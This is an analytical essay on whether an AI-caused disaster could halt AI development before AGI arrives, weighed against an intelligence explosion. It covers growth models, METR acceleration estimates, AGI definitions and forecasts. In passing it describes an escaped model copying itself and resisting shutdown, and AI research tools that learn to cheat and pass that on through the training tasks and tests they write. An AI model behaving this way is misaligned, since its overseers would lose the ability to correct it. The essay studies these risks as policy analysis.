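On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay. The company wanted time to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment. It also paused the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

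*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened, so investors did not seem to mind the pause.

Anthropic's six-week delay will probably have very little effect on the pace of AI, because the company postponed one stage of training and carried on with its research. The AI Futures Project modelled the delay and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

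Making companies wait before they use each new model for AI research would do more. Amodei wants a law that requires a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which Lifland estimates would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, which would delay full automation by about two weeks if the company kept to it. These estimates come from a model with wide uncertainty, but even the strictest of these measures would delay full automation only by months.

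Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build it first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. Lifland, by contrast, wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate a slowdown with China. If the talks failed, he would want companies to resume as slowly as they could without losing to China.

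### What governments did

Governments mostly responded with questions and proposals. In October Henna Virkkunen, a vice-president of the European Commission, disclosed that the EU's AI Office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their security, monitoring and use of outside evaluators. The office had decided that the documents the companies volunteered were not enough, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the EU's AI Act applies to these incidents.

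By 6 December the Commission was assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal investigations could open that month and lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. Such fines would give the companies a reason to test their models more carefully, but not to stop building them.

On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. He can't compel any country to join such a framework.

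Legislation is slow even when politicians agree they need it. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei points out that AI can change completely in the several years the US Congress may take to act. He wants the government to be able to block the release of unsafe models, much as it can ground unsafe aircraft. He thinks stronger measures might be necessary if AI systems come to resemble nuclear materials more than aeroplanes.

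### The closing window

Governments that wait for a disaster may no longer be able to stop AI development. Barnett (2026) argues this in *The Closing Window* by examining what could make a plan for restraint fail. Under the plan, governments would ban any training run that used more than a set amount of computing. They would move all but the smallest groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips, restrict some research and check one another's compliance. People could keep using existing models.

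Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, identifies 15 developments that would weaken such a plan and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

| Development | How it would weaken restraint | Reversing it |
|---|---|---|
| Untracked existing chips | Smugglers, uncooperative states or military sites hold chips that inspectors can't find | Difficult |
| Untracked new chips | More factories in more places learn to make them | Difficult |
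| Defeated monitoring | Developers hide what their chips are doing | Possible |
| Distributed training | Developers train one large model across many small sites | Difficult |
| Better algorithms | A dangerous model takes fewer chips to train each year | Almost impossible |
| New methods | A new kind of AI needs much less training, or models become dangerous when they run for longer | Almost impossible |
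| Failed research limits | Scientists continue forbidden research, perhaps in secret | Difficult |
| A dangerous model exists | Nobody can prove that its developer has deleted every copy | Almost impossible |
| A dangerous model gets out | Anyone with a few chips can run it | Almost impossible |
| An autonomous model gets out | It copies itself and resists attempts to shut it down | Almost impossible |
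| Dependence and public support | The economy relies on AI and voters want more of it | Difficult |
| Company influence | AI companies lobby against limits | Possible |
| Refused inspections | Rival states won't let one another check | Possible |
| Weak enforcement | Countries that break the rules expect no punishment | Possible |
| Geopolitical change | AI development spreads to more countries, or the United States and China go to war | Difficult |

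The plan concentrates on training because training a model is much easier to detect than running one. Developers may need 10,000 or even 100,000 chips to train a leading model, but only a few to run it. Once a dangerous model exists, inspectors would have to watch even small computers, so Barnett wants governments to act before then. He counts a model as dangerous if it could cause a catastrophe itself, help somebody build another model that could, or do either after modification.

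Better algorithms set a time limit on any plan of this kind. Estimates of how quickly they reduce the computing needed for a given level of ability range from threefold to sixtyfold a year. Suppose, with invented numbers, that training a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips today and that inspectors can't find groups of fewer than 100. The limit fails once the number of chips needed has fallen a thousandfold. If it falls by a factor of k each year, this takes

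log(1,000) / log(k)

years, which is about 6.3 years when k is 3 but only 1.7 years when k is 60. Restrictions on research could buy more time, but they would be harder to enforce if AI systems could do the research themselves.

The developments can also make one another worse. Untracked chips, for instance, matter more as algorithms improve, because each hidden group of chips can train a more capable model. Barnett says nobody knows where the points of no return are, and that governments may recognise one only after passing it. He recommends less demanding steps now, such as tracking chips and keeping their production in few places, so that governments can act later if they choose to.

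His ratings are judgements rather than measurements, and they depend on one plan. Governments willing to accept less certainty might manage with weaker controls. But a halt has to hold for decades in every country able to build AI, so it would need controls at least as strict as those in his plan.

### Could an accident change politics in time?

A severe accident could change politics much faster than ordinary debate does. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in Japan in March 2011, Germany's government ordered its oldest reactors to close within days, although it had extended their working lives only months earlier. Japan had relied on nuclear power for more than a quarter of its electricity, but by May 2012 it had no reactor running. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could already require AI companies to slow down with very little preparation.

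Three of the four developments that Barnett's table lists as reversible are political: company influence, refused inspections and weak enforcement. A disaster might turn voters against AI companies and persuade rival governments to accept inspectors. As Barnett notes, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. But a disaster could not make researchers forget a better algorithm or retrieve a model that thousands of people had downloaded. An accident next year could therefore do more to stop AI than the same accident five years later. An accident that also destroyed chip factories would make restraint easier, since governments would have fewer chips to find.

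For an accident to halt AI development, the fear it caused would also have to last. Japan began restarting its reactors for good in 2015, partly because imported fuel was expensive. Germany closed its last reactor in 2023, but China had built dozens in the meantime. If one country stopped developing AI and another did not, the second would take the lead and development would continue.

People would also need to know that AI was responsible. When Hugging Face disclosed its break-in, it could not say whose model had carried out the attack. In a pandemic, it might take years to find out whether AI had helped somebody make the virus. Covid-19 killed many millions of people, and some scientists and intelligence agencies suspect that it began with a laboratory accident. Nobody has proved this, and governments have tightened some rules on risky virus research but have not agreed to a worldwide ban.

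### How severe would it have to be?

In past cases, whether people gave up a technology after an accident did not depend only on how many people died. The *Hindenburg* fire killed 36 people and helped end the use of passenger airships. In 1977 two airliners collided on the ground in Tenerife and killed 583, but people kept flying because nothing else could take them so far so fast. After a gas leak from a pesticide factory in Bhopal, India, killed thousands in 1984, governments tightened safety rules and companies kept making pesticides.

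An AI accident that killed thousands of people in one country would therefore probably lead to strict new rules, a pause of months or years, and perhaps a ban in that country. It might have a larger effect if people saw it as a warning of something worse, since the scientists who postponed their DNA experiments in 1974 acted before anyone had died. But they postponed only some experiments, for a short time, and had little money at stake.

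A disaster would probably have to be worse than any industrial accident so far to frighten governments into halting AI everywhere. It would have to harm or terrify the United States and China in particular, and leave little doubt that AI had caused it. Both governments would also have to believe that continuing was more dangerous than trusting the other to stop. Millions of deaths might convince them, but no precedent shows that they would.

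## How does the scenario differ from an intelligence explosion?

In an intelligence explosion, AI systems take over the work of improving AI, so progress speeds up instead of stopping. The two scenarios could begin with very similar systems. Mythos Preview became good at hacking because Anthropic had made it better at coding and reasoning, and AI research depends on the same skills.

### Good's argument and its newer forms

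The statistician I. J. Good set out the argument for an intelligence explosion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. Good called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to control it.

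His argument gives a reason to expect improvement but doesn't show how fast it would happen. A machine might design a successor that is only 1% better, and the next 1% might take twice as long to find. Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, restated the argument as a question about "cognitive reinvestment": how much intelligence does a system gain by using its intelligence to improve itself?

Good's explosion also starts late, with a machine that is better than people at everything. In newer versions of the argument, the explosion starts when AI can do the work of AI researchers, even if it is still bad at other things.

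*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which William MacAskill co-wrote, applies this reasoning to research in general. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. The research effort of AI systems could grow 25-fold a year, because the computing power available to run them was growing about 2.5-fold a year and their efficiency about tenfold. This makes little difference while AI does only a small part of the world's research. But if people and AI each contribute one unit of effort in one year, they contribute 1.04 and 25 units the next, so the total rises from 2 to about 26. MacAskill and his co-author expect a century of technological progress in less than a decade, with slower progress in fields such as drug development, where experiments take a long time.

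### A simple growth model

A short model shows when self-improvement runs away. Let S be the quality of AI software, measured by how much research it can do on a fixed set of chips. Let E be the total research effort that people and AI have put into improving it so far. Suppose that

S = E^r.

The exponent r measures how much software quality improves as total research effort grows. If r is 1, doubling the effort doubles the quality. If r is 0.7, doubling the effort raises quality by only about 62%, because the easiest improvements came first. If r is 1.2, doubling the effort raises quality by about 130%.

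Once AI does all the research, effort grows in proportion to the quality of the software:

dE/dt = kS = kE^r,

where k is a constant that depends on the number of chips. Dividing both sides by E gives the proportional growth rate of effort, kE^(r − 1). If r is above 1, this rate rises as effort accumulates, and growth runs away. If r is exactly 1, the rate stays the same and growth is exponential. If r is below 1, the rate falls. The software keeps improving, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

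Doubling S requires total effort to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling of S therefore takes 2^((1 − r)/r) times as long as the one before. This factor is about 0.89 when r is 1.2 and about 1.35 when r is 0.7. The table shows how long the doublings take if the first takes a year.

| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 12 months | 10.7 months | 9.5 months | 4.2 months |
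| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 0.7 | 12 months | 16.2 months | 21.7 months | 14.5 years |

Even in the runaway case, growth speeds up slowly at first. When r is 1.2, the doubling time halves only after six doublings, which take more than four and a half years. The formula gives infinitely good software after about nine years, which is impossible, so some limit outside the model would have to end the growth before then.

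### What the model leaves out

The most important omission is computing power for experiments. AI researchers have to test their ideas, and a test can take thousands of chips for days or weeks. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) makes the simple assumption that labour and computing power for experiments matter about equally. Under that assumption, a hundred times as much labour makes research only ten times as fast if the number of chips is fixed.

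In the growth model, this means that effort grows with the square root of S:

dE/dt = k√S = kE^(r/2).

Each doubling is now faster than the last only if r is above 2. When r is 1.2, each doubling takes about 1.26 times as long as the last, so growth slows instead of exploding. Better software might loosen this limit by letting researchers learn more from smaller experiments.

Any other step that AI can't speed up has a similar effect. Kwa, a researcher at METR, makes this point about coding. If researchers spend half their time writing code and half on other necessary work, even instant coding could at most double their output.

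The model also holds the number of chips fixed, whereas AI companies keep buying more. MacAskill and his co-author thought in 2025 that the largest training runs could grow roughly another 10,000-fold before running into limits on electricity and other inputs. More chips would speed up research whatever the value of r, but the number in use could grow only as fast as people built factories and power stations. The value of r could also start above 1 and fall as good ideas run out, which would cause a burst of rapid progress and then a slowdown.

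### Signs of acceleration in 2026

AI has already begun to speed up AI research. The best evidence comes from METR, whose staff spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to AI and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it.

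The estimate is uncertain. METR's main measure, which combines scores on many tests, gave a speed-up of 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's two possible explanations for the gap are that the scores of Anthropic's earlier models were too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to the tests less than its rivals do.

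Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the analysis of bottlenecks is among the redactions. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, the process Good described.)

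Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, argues that doubling the pace of overall progress implies a much larger speed-up in researchers' labour. Progress comes partly from better software and partly from more computing power for training. If each had contributed half of past progress and computing power kept growing at its old rate, software would have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra allows for a range of two to three. Since labour is only one of two equally important inputs to better software, she squares these figures to get a labour speed-up of four to nine times. She raises her estimate to about ten because faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster. Anthropic's staff informally put the figure at about 12.

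Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But METR's result doesn't show that it will compound. In the growth model, research would speed up when AI joined in even if r were 0.7, and only later measurements would show that each doubling was taking longer than the last. A change of method can also speed up progress for a while. Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of AI ability and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. METR thinks causes other than AI's help probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025.

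OpenAI has measured how often its agents complete research tasks without help. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the agents completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, their success rate rose from 13% to 35%. Over the same months, researchers changed which tasks they gave to agents, so some of the improvement may come from better delegation rather than better agents.

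The agents are still weaker at deciding what to work on. OpenAI's researchers complained about the agents' judgement, and they credited people with the ideas they sampled from the work on GPT-6 Astra. But they said OpenAI's coding agent had helped produce key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means Claude did most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervised. The estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

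### The two scenarios compared

| | Tool disaster that halts AI | Intelligence explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Ability required | Great skill at one harmful task, or control of something important | Skill at every necessary part of AI research |
| Speed | Minutes to months | Probably months to years |
| AI progress | Stops for decades or for good | Accelerates until it meets a limit |
| Power afterwards | Surviving people, with weaker institutions | AI systems, or the people who control them |
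| Warning | Smaller accidents, if people learn from them | A faster pace of research, visible mainly inside AI companies |
| Chance of recovery | Good if enough people and knowledge survive | Poor if the AI systems resist correction |

A harmful tool needs only one great strength, as long as its opponents have no time to exploit its weaknesses. An intelligence explosion is harder to start because a single serious weakness can hold up the whole research process. If an AI writes excellent code but can't tell a promising experiment from a useless one, it has to wait for a person to choose. But no AI has to defeat anyone to start an explosion, since AI companies are trying to automate their research and they supply the chips, electricity and data.

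An intelligence explosion would probably take longer than the fastest tool disasters. The Slammer worm reached most of its targets in ten minutes, while the software in the runaway example still takes months to double for the tenth time. Governments might still find an explosion too fast. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* imagines the past century's events happening ten times as fast, which would compress the Cuban missile crisis from 13 days to 31 hours. People would not think or negotiate any faster. They would also face one such crisis after another, whereas a tool disaster might involve only one.

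The plainest difference is that AI progress stops in this scenario but accelerates in an intelligence explosion, so each scenario can prevent the other. An explosion needs working data centres, a supply of chips and companies that can pay for them. To halt AI development, a disaster would have to destroy these things or governments would have to shut them down. Conversely, if an explosion had already produced AGI, a tool disaster could no longer halt development before AGI. If development were only delayed, developers could resume work with the models they had saved, and an explosion could follow a few years later.

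A disaster caused by AI tools could happen without anyone gaining power. A virus could wreck power grids, or a warning system could set off a nuclear war by mistake, but neither would govern afterwards. Authority would pass to whichever governments or local groups could still supply food and keep order. An intelligence explosion, by contrast, would create an enormous new source of power. AI systems would hold that power themselves if they did not accept human control. Otherwise, it would belong to whoever gave them instructions, which might be one company or government. MacAskill and his co-author treat a takeover by such people as a separate danger from a takeover by AI.

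An intelligence explosion could also turn out well. They think it might bring longer healthy lives, great wealth and better ways for people to cooperate. A disaster caused by AI tools might end a dangerous race to build AGI, but only by causing terrible harm.

People may see small hacking incidents before a large one, but a false nuclear alarm could be disastrous the first time people acted on it. An intelligence explosion should be easier to see coming because the pace of research rises first, but most of the evidence is private. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models it had in mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. On 10 November Anthropic said in an amended stock-market filing that it had met its threshold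 for AI-accelerated progress, because of what it expected from future models.

The abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. A test can't show how much better a new model is if the old one already passed nearly all of it.

Recovery from a tool disaster depends on who and what survives, and it might take centuries, but the tool would not usually work against the people rebuilding. After an intelligence explosion that went badly, people might be alive and well fed but have no chance of recovering, because far more capable systems would oppose them. If AI systems still accepted correction, people could recover from serious mistakes even if AI advanced very quickly.

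### Sudden and gradual catastrophes

An intelligence explosion might cause a disaster suddenly, while AI tools might cause one gradually. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) makes a similar distinction. In a decisive catastrophe, one abrupt event destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. The paper's main example is a superintelligence that turns the world's resources into paperclips. The superintelligence can reach all the important infrastructure, and each gain in power helps it gain more.

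In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller harms gradually weaken society until a shock causes a collapse from which people never recover. No single AI system takes over, and none has to be superintelligent. Kasirzadeh imagines a 2035 in which fake videos and constant surveillance have destroyed trust, cyberattacks have become common, and AI trading has made markets unstable. An AI-driven attack then cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash and people riot. Governments that might once have organised a joint response are too busy with their own crises, and some go to war.

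The accumulative account fits a halt caused by several failures at once, such as a pandemic during a long series of cyberattacks. It also explains why a modest tool might be enough to start the final collapse, since the last shock to an already fragile society can be much smaller than the total damage.

But many tool disasters don't fit either type well. A nuclear war that followed a false alarm would be as abrupt as any decisive catastrophe, although the warning system would be neither superintelligent nor trying to gain power. Kasirzadeh notes that a narrow but uncontrollable AI could also cause a decisive catastrophe. The warning system doesn't fit the rest of her description, though, because it would not spread through the world's infrastructure or grow stronger with each success. It would make one mistake, and people would do the damage with existing weapons.

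Both of Kasirzadeh's types also end in extinction or a permanent decline. A tool disaster could stop AI development for 50 years while most people survived and eventually rebuilt their societies, so it would count as a halt without being an existential catastrophe. She considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is much more interconnected, as the rapid spread of Covid-19 showed. This is a good reason to expect a collapse to spread further, but it doesn't show that people could never recover.

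An intelligence explosion can also be gradual. AI might take over research over several years, with people approving each step because the previous one had gone well. By the time anyone wanted to stop, companies and governments might depend on the new systems too much to turn them off. Kasirzadeh leaves open whether there are more than two types of AI existential risk. Whether harm is sudden or gradual matters less for what happens to AI development than whether it destroys the means of doing AI research or adds to them.

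### When the tool does AI research

The two scenarios overlap if people lose control of a tool that automates AI research, because AI development would then continue without their supervision. Such a tool could fall well short of AGI, since it might be good at little besides designing and training models.

A company could lose control of its AI models without any of them escaping. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it needs six months to develop each new model and four weeks to check it for dangerous behaviour. If AI makes development ten times as fast but doesn't speed up checking, the next model is ready in less than three weeks, before the last one has been fully checked. The company can wait, or it can let an unchecked model start work on its successor. If it repeatedly chooses not to wait, its staff may no longer understand the systems they are running or know which earlier version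 was safe.

Faults could then pass from one generation of AI tools to the next. In April, people at Anthropic found that some of its training tasks rewarded cheating, and they could correct those faults. If an AI tool wrote the training tasks, a tool that had learned to cheat might write tasks that taught its successor to cheat too. The tool might also help design the tests meant to detect the problem. It would not need a plan to take over, since each generation could simply be trying to get good scores.

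Checking AI's work is slow even when people can examine it in detail. OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results from an internal model in October. The next day, it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. A mathematical proof is either right or wrong, and a computer can sometimes check it, but researchers have no comparable test for whether a new model has acquired dangerous goals.

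Both leading companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, recognise the danger. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that developers "must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". Kaplan was responding to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that companies set common limits on their models' capabilities and cross each limit only after they had become better at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

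One measure they might use is pretraining loss, which records how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. It is hard to use as a limit by itself because it does not measure what a model learns in the second stage, reinforcement learning. A company could stay within the limit and still train a model that is much better at AI research.

In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI says that it hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and that people would supervise it. For now, people decide what OpenAI researches and whether to pause or release a system. The company adds that rapid self-improvement is not necessarily something it should pursue.

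Control could weaken well before AI does all the research. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) objected that the company's argument overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before full automation. A person might still approve every experiment, but if the number of experiments grows tenfold, that person has a tenth of the time to think about each one.

People could lose control of a research tool without an intelligence explosion following. If r were low or experiments needed more chips than the company had, progress would slow down and people would have time to catch up. A tool that escaped from the company would probably have fewer chips, which would slow its research further. The tool might also cause a disaster serious enough to halt AI development before it produced anything more general. But if research kept producing large enough gains and the chips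 kept running, the tool would build its own successors, and people would eventually lose control of AGI too.

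## Which would come first?

AGI will probably come before any halt caused by AI tools, and some people say it has already come. But if AGI means something that may take decades to build, tools will have much more time to cause a disaster first.

### Who says AGI has arrived

*Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (Bauschard, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". He suggested that people might someday look back on the release as the start of an era, but he did not say that Astra had passed a test for AGI.

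Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, went further and declared that AGI had arrived, Revell (2026) reports in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*. It was his second such declaration of the year, and the title of TechSpot's article, *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*, points out his commercial interest. The consultancy Forrester agrees with him. Its *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* argues that Astra meets a definition the firm published 13 months earlier. That definition requires AI to be effective within a specific domain and under close supervision, which most other definitions would treat as a description of a tool.

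Bauschard, who writes about education, calls Astra "proto-AGI" and thinks it has not shown human-level intelligence across the full range of real life. Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as saying in early 2026 that AGI "could arrive in 5 years". On a scale devised by DeepMind researchers, today's systems rate as "emerging" AGI but not yet "competent" AGI.

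Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi reject the whole debate. In *AI as Social Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they call it a scandal that people still argue about AI in terms of a sudden leap from human level to superintelligence, an idea they trace to 1990s science fiction.

### Three stricter definitions

In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues define AGI as AI that matches the mental versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They adapted tests that psychologists use on people and divided ability into ten areas, including reasoning, vision and speed. Each area is worth 10 points, and AGI requires all 100. GPT-4 scored 27, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 57. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but none for long-term memory storage, the ability to learn new things and remember them.

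Models have improved a lot since then. On Epoch AI's index of general capability, the best score rose from about 153 in November 2025 to 162 in June 2026. The index doesn't measure the ten abilities separately, so it can't show whether newer models have overcome the weakness in memory. The best systems of late 2026 would probably score well above 57, but even one serious weakness would keep them from counting as AGI.

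No system is close to meeting Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's economic definition of artificial general intelligence, which requires doing nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at human cost or less. Even in research, a field that suits AI, agents do far better when a computer can check the answer than when the task is open-ended. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) report in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that leading agents wrote.

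Aguirre defines full AGI as a system that combines high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. In early 2025 he thought that OpenAI's o3 model, with suitable software around it, might already count as partial AGI in mathematics, programming and some sciences. The best systems of late 2026 are much stronger in all of these fields. But a full AGI could run a company without help, and OpenAI's researchers still complain about their agents' judgement. On this definition, today's systems most lack autonomy that people can depend on.

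| Definition of AGI | Do the best systems of late 2026 meet it? | Main gap | Could a tool disaster still come first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective in one domain under close supervision | Yes | None | No |
| Matches an educated adult in ten mental abilities | Probably not | Long-term memory, when last scored | Yes, though perhaps not for long |
| Does nearly all valuable work at human cost | No | Physical and open-ended work | Yes, probably for years |
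| Combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence | No | Dependable autonomy | Yes |

### Why uneven ability divides people

People disagree about how capable AI is because some judge it by its best work, where it outperforms experts, and others by its worst, where it makes mistakes no competent adult would make. An average score can't settle the argument, because a system with full marks in nine of the ten areas and none in the last would score 90, but *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) stresses that this definition requires parity across the full profile.

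It can also be unclear what counts as the system. In August, Nvidia announced a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which an agent has to work out the rules and goal of an unfamiliar game by playing it. The model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which had scored about 30% without Nvidia's software, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 in *奥特曼最后一战！4个月后，交付AGI* (2026). Nvidia left the model unchanged but added a memory that persists when the model runs out of room for text, and a supervising program that redirects the agent when it repeats itself without making progress.

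François Chollet, who created the benchmark, replied within hours that Nvidia had solved only the public demonstration games, not the full benchmark. Even so, the result suggests that ordinary software can make up for some of a model's weaknesses. Someone might therefore conclude that the model is not AGI after testing it alone, but not after testing the whole system.

The definition of AGI doesn't change how dangerous a system is. An agent that forgets everything overnight could still cripple a power company in an afternoon. The definition only affects whether such an attack counts as a disaster before AGI or after it.

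### The chance that a halt comes first

Let t be the chance in any year that AI tools cause a halt, and let g be the chance that developers build AGI that year, assuming neither has happened yet. Suppose t and g stay the same every year.

The chance that the halt comes in the first year is t. For it to come first in the second year, neither event can have happened in the first, and the chance of that is about 1 − t − g. The second year therefore adds (1 − t − g)t to the total, the third adds (1 − t − g)²t, and so on. Adding up all the years gives

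t + (1 − t − g)t + (1 − t − g)²t + … = t / (t + g).

The answer is approximate because it ignores the small chance that both events happen in the same year.

The chance that the halt comes first depends heavily on g, as two examples with invented numbers show. If t is 1% and g is 20%, the chance is 1/21, or about 5%. If g is 5% instead, the chance rises to 1/6, or about 17%, because the tools have more years in which to cause a halt, even though they are no more dangerous in any one year. The average wait until one of the two events happens is 1/(t + g), which is about five years in the first case and 17 in the second.

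Even 1% a year may be much too high for t, since most disasters would cause only a delay. If t were 0.1%, the two answers would fall to about 0.5% and 2%.

### Why the real chances change

In reality, t and g change from year to year. The danger from hacking tools may rise as open-weight models catch up with the best private ones, then fall as people fix their software. The chance of reaching AGI may rise as AI speeds up research. If AGI is only a few years away, a later rise in t would hardly affect which comes first.

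The two chances are also linked. Better coding skills can raise both. A moderate accident could lower g by leading governments to restrict AI, which would leave more time for a worse accident. A race to build AGI could also lead to war. In Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, Aguirre suggests that rivals might begin by sabotaging training runs or attacking chip factories, and that the race might end when they had destroyed one another's ability to continue. That would be a halt, though AI tools would not necessarily have caused it.

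Uncertainty about g makes a halt more likely to come first than a single best guess suggests. Suppose t is 1% and g is equally likely to be 20% or 5%. Using the average g, 12.5%, gives a halt about a 7% chance of coming first. But the chance is about 5% if g is 20% and 17% if g is 5%, so the correct figure is their average, about 11%. Most of that 11% comes from the case where g is 5% and AGI is likely to take longer.

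### What forecasters expect

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has given the end of 2026 as his date for AGI, according to 新智元. The outlet argues that he needs to be able to claim AGI before OpenAI goes public next year.

The blogger Scott Alexander gives more detailed forecasts in *My AI Opinions*, published on Astral Codex Ten. He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. This is easier than doing nearly all valuable work because it leaves out physical jobs. He puts the chance of AGI at 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045.

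These figures imply a value for g. Between 2027 and 2034, the chance that AGI has not arrived falls from 75% to 50%, so the average yearly chance of reaching it is

1 − (0.50 / 0.75)^(1/7) ≈ 5.6%.

If t were 1%, a number invented for illustration, a halt would have about a 15% chance of coming first. The slower of the two illustrations is therefore close to what Alexander's forecast implies.

Other forecasts are harder to use. Observatory Agent Phenomenology, an online digest, reports a February 2026 survey of 59 AI safety leaders, whose median forecasts were AGI by 2033 and a 25% risk of extinction. People who work on AI safety usually do so because they think the danger is serious, so their risk estimates may be higher than those of other experts. At the other extreme, the 2023 derailment forecast gave AGI only a 0.4% chance by 2043.

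None of these forecasts gives a separate figure for a disaster that AI tools cause before AGI. The nearest is Alexander's 50% chance of a "warning shot", a disaster or near-disaster that scares people about AI as much as the attacks of 11 September 2001 scared them about terrorism. His estimate covers the period before AI becomes able to eliminate humanity, which could extend years past AGI. A warning shot would also fall far short of a halt. US airlines, for example, were flying again within days of the 2001 attacks.

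Alexander's reasons are more helpful than his estimate. He thinks AI systems are becoming useful faster than their worst mistakes are becoming rare. People might therefore give an important job to a system that is clever enough to do great harm but foolish enough to do it while people can still respond. But he also expects people to be slow to put AI in charge of dangerous systems, so a laboratory might build superintelligence before AI controls anything that could cause such a disaster.

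His argument that AGI would come first is convincing for weapons and power grids, because somebody has to decide to give AI control of them. It is weaker for hacking tools, which can attack systems whose owners never chose to use AI.

### Would it help to slow AGI down?

Slowing AGI while tools keep improving gives the tools more time to cause a disaster. In the illustrations, cutting g from 20% to 5% raised the chance of a halt coming first from 5% to 17%. To keep that chance at 5%, people would also have to cut t from 1% a year to 0.25%.

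But AGI may be dangerous too, and a slower approach could make it safer. Suppose, with another invented number, that AGI has a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe if developers build it quickly. The total risk on the fast path is then

1/21 + (20/21 × 20%) ≈ 24%.

On the slow path, the risk from tools alone is 17%. The total risk is lower than on the fast path only if the extra years reduce the risk from AGI itself from 20% to less than about 9%. This comparison treats the two kinds of catastrophe as equally bad, which makes the slow path look worse than it is if people could eventually recover from a halt but not from a takeover by AGI.

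Aguirre wants to reduce both risks by building controllable tools instead of AGI. He proposes that governments track the computing power AI uses, set firm limits on how much anyone can use to train or run a system, and hold developers strictly liable for harm from systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Less powerful tools would face lighter rules.

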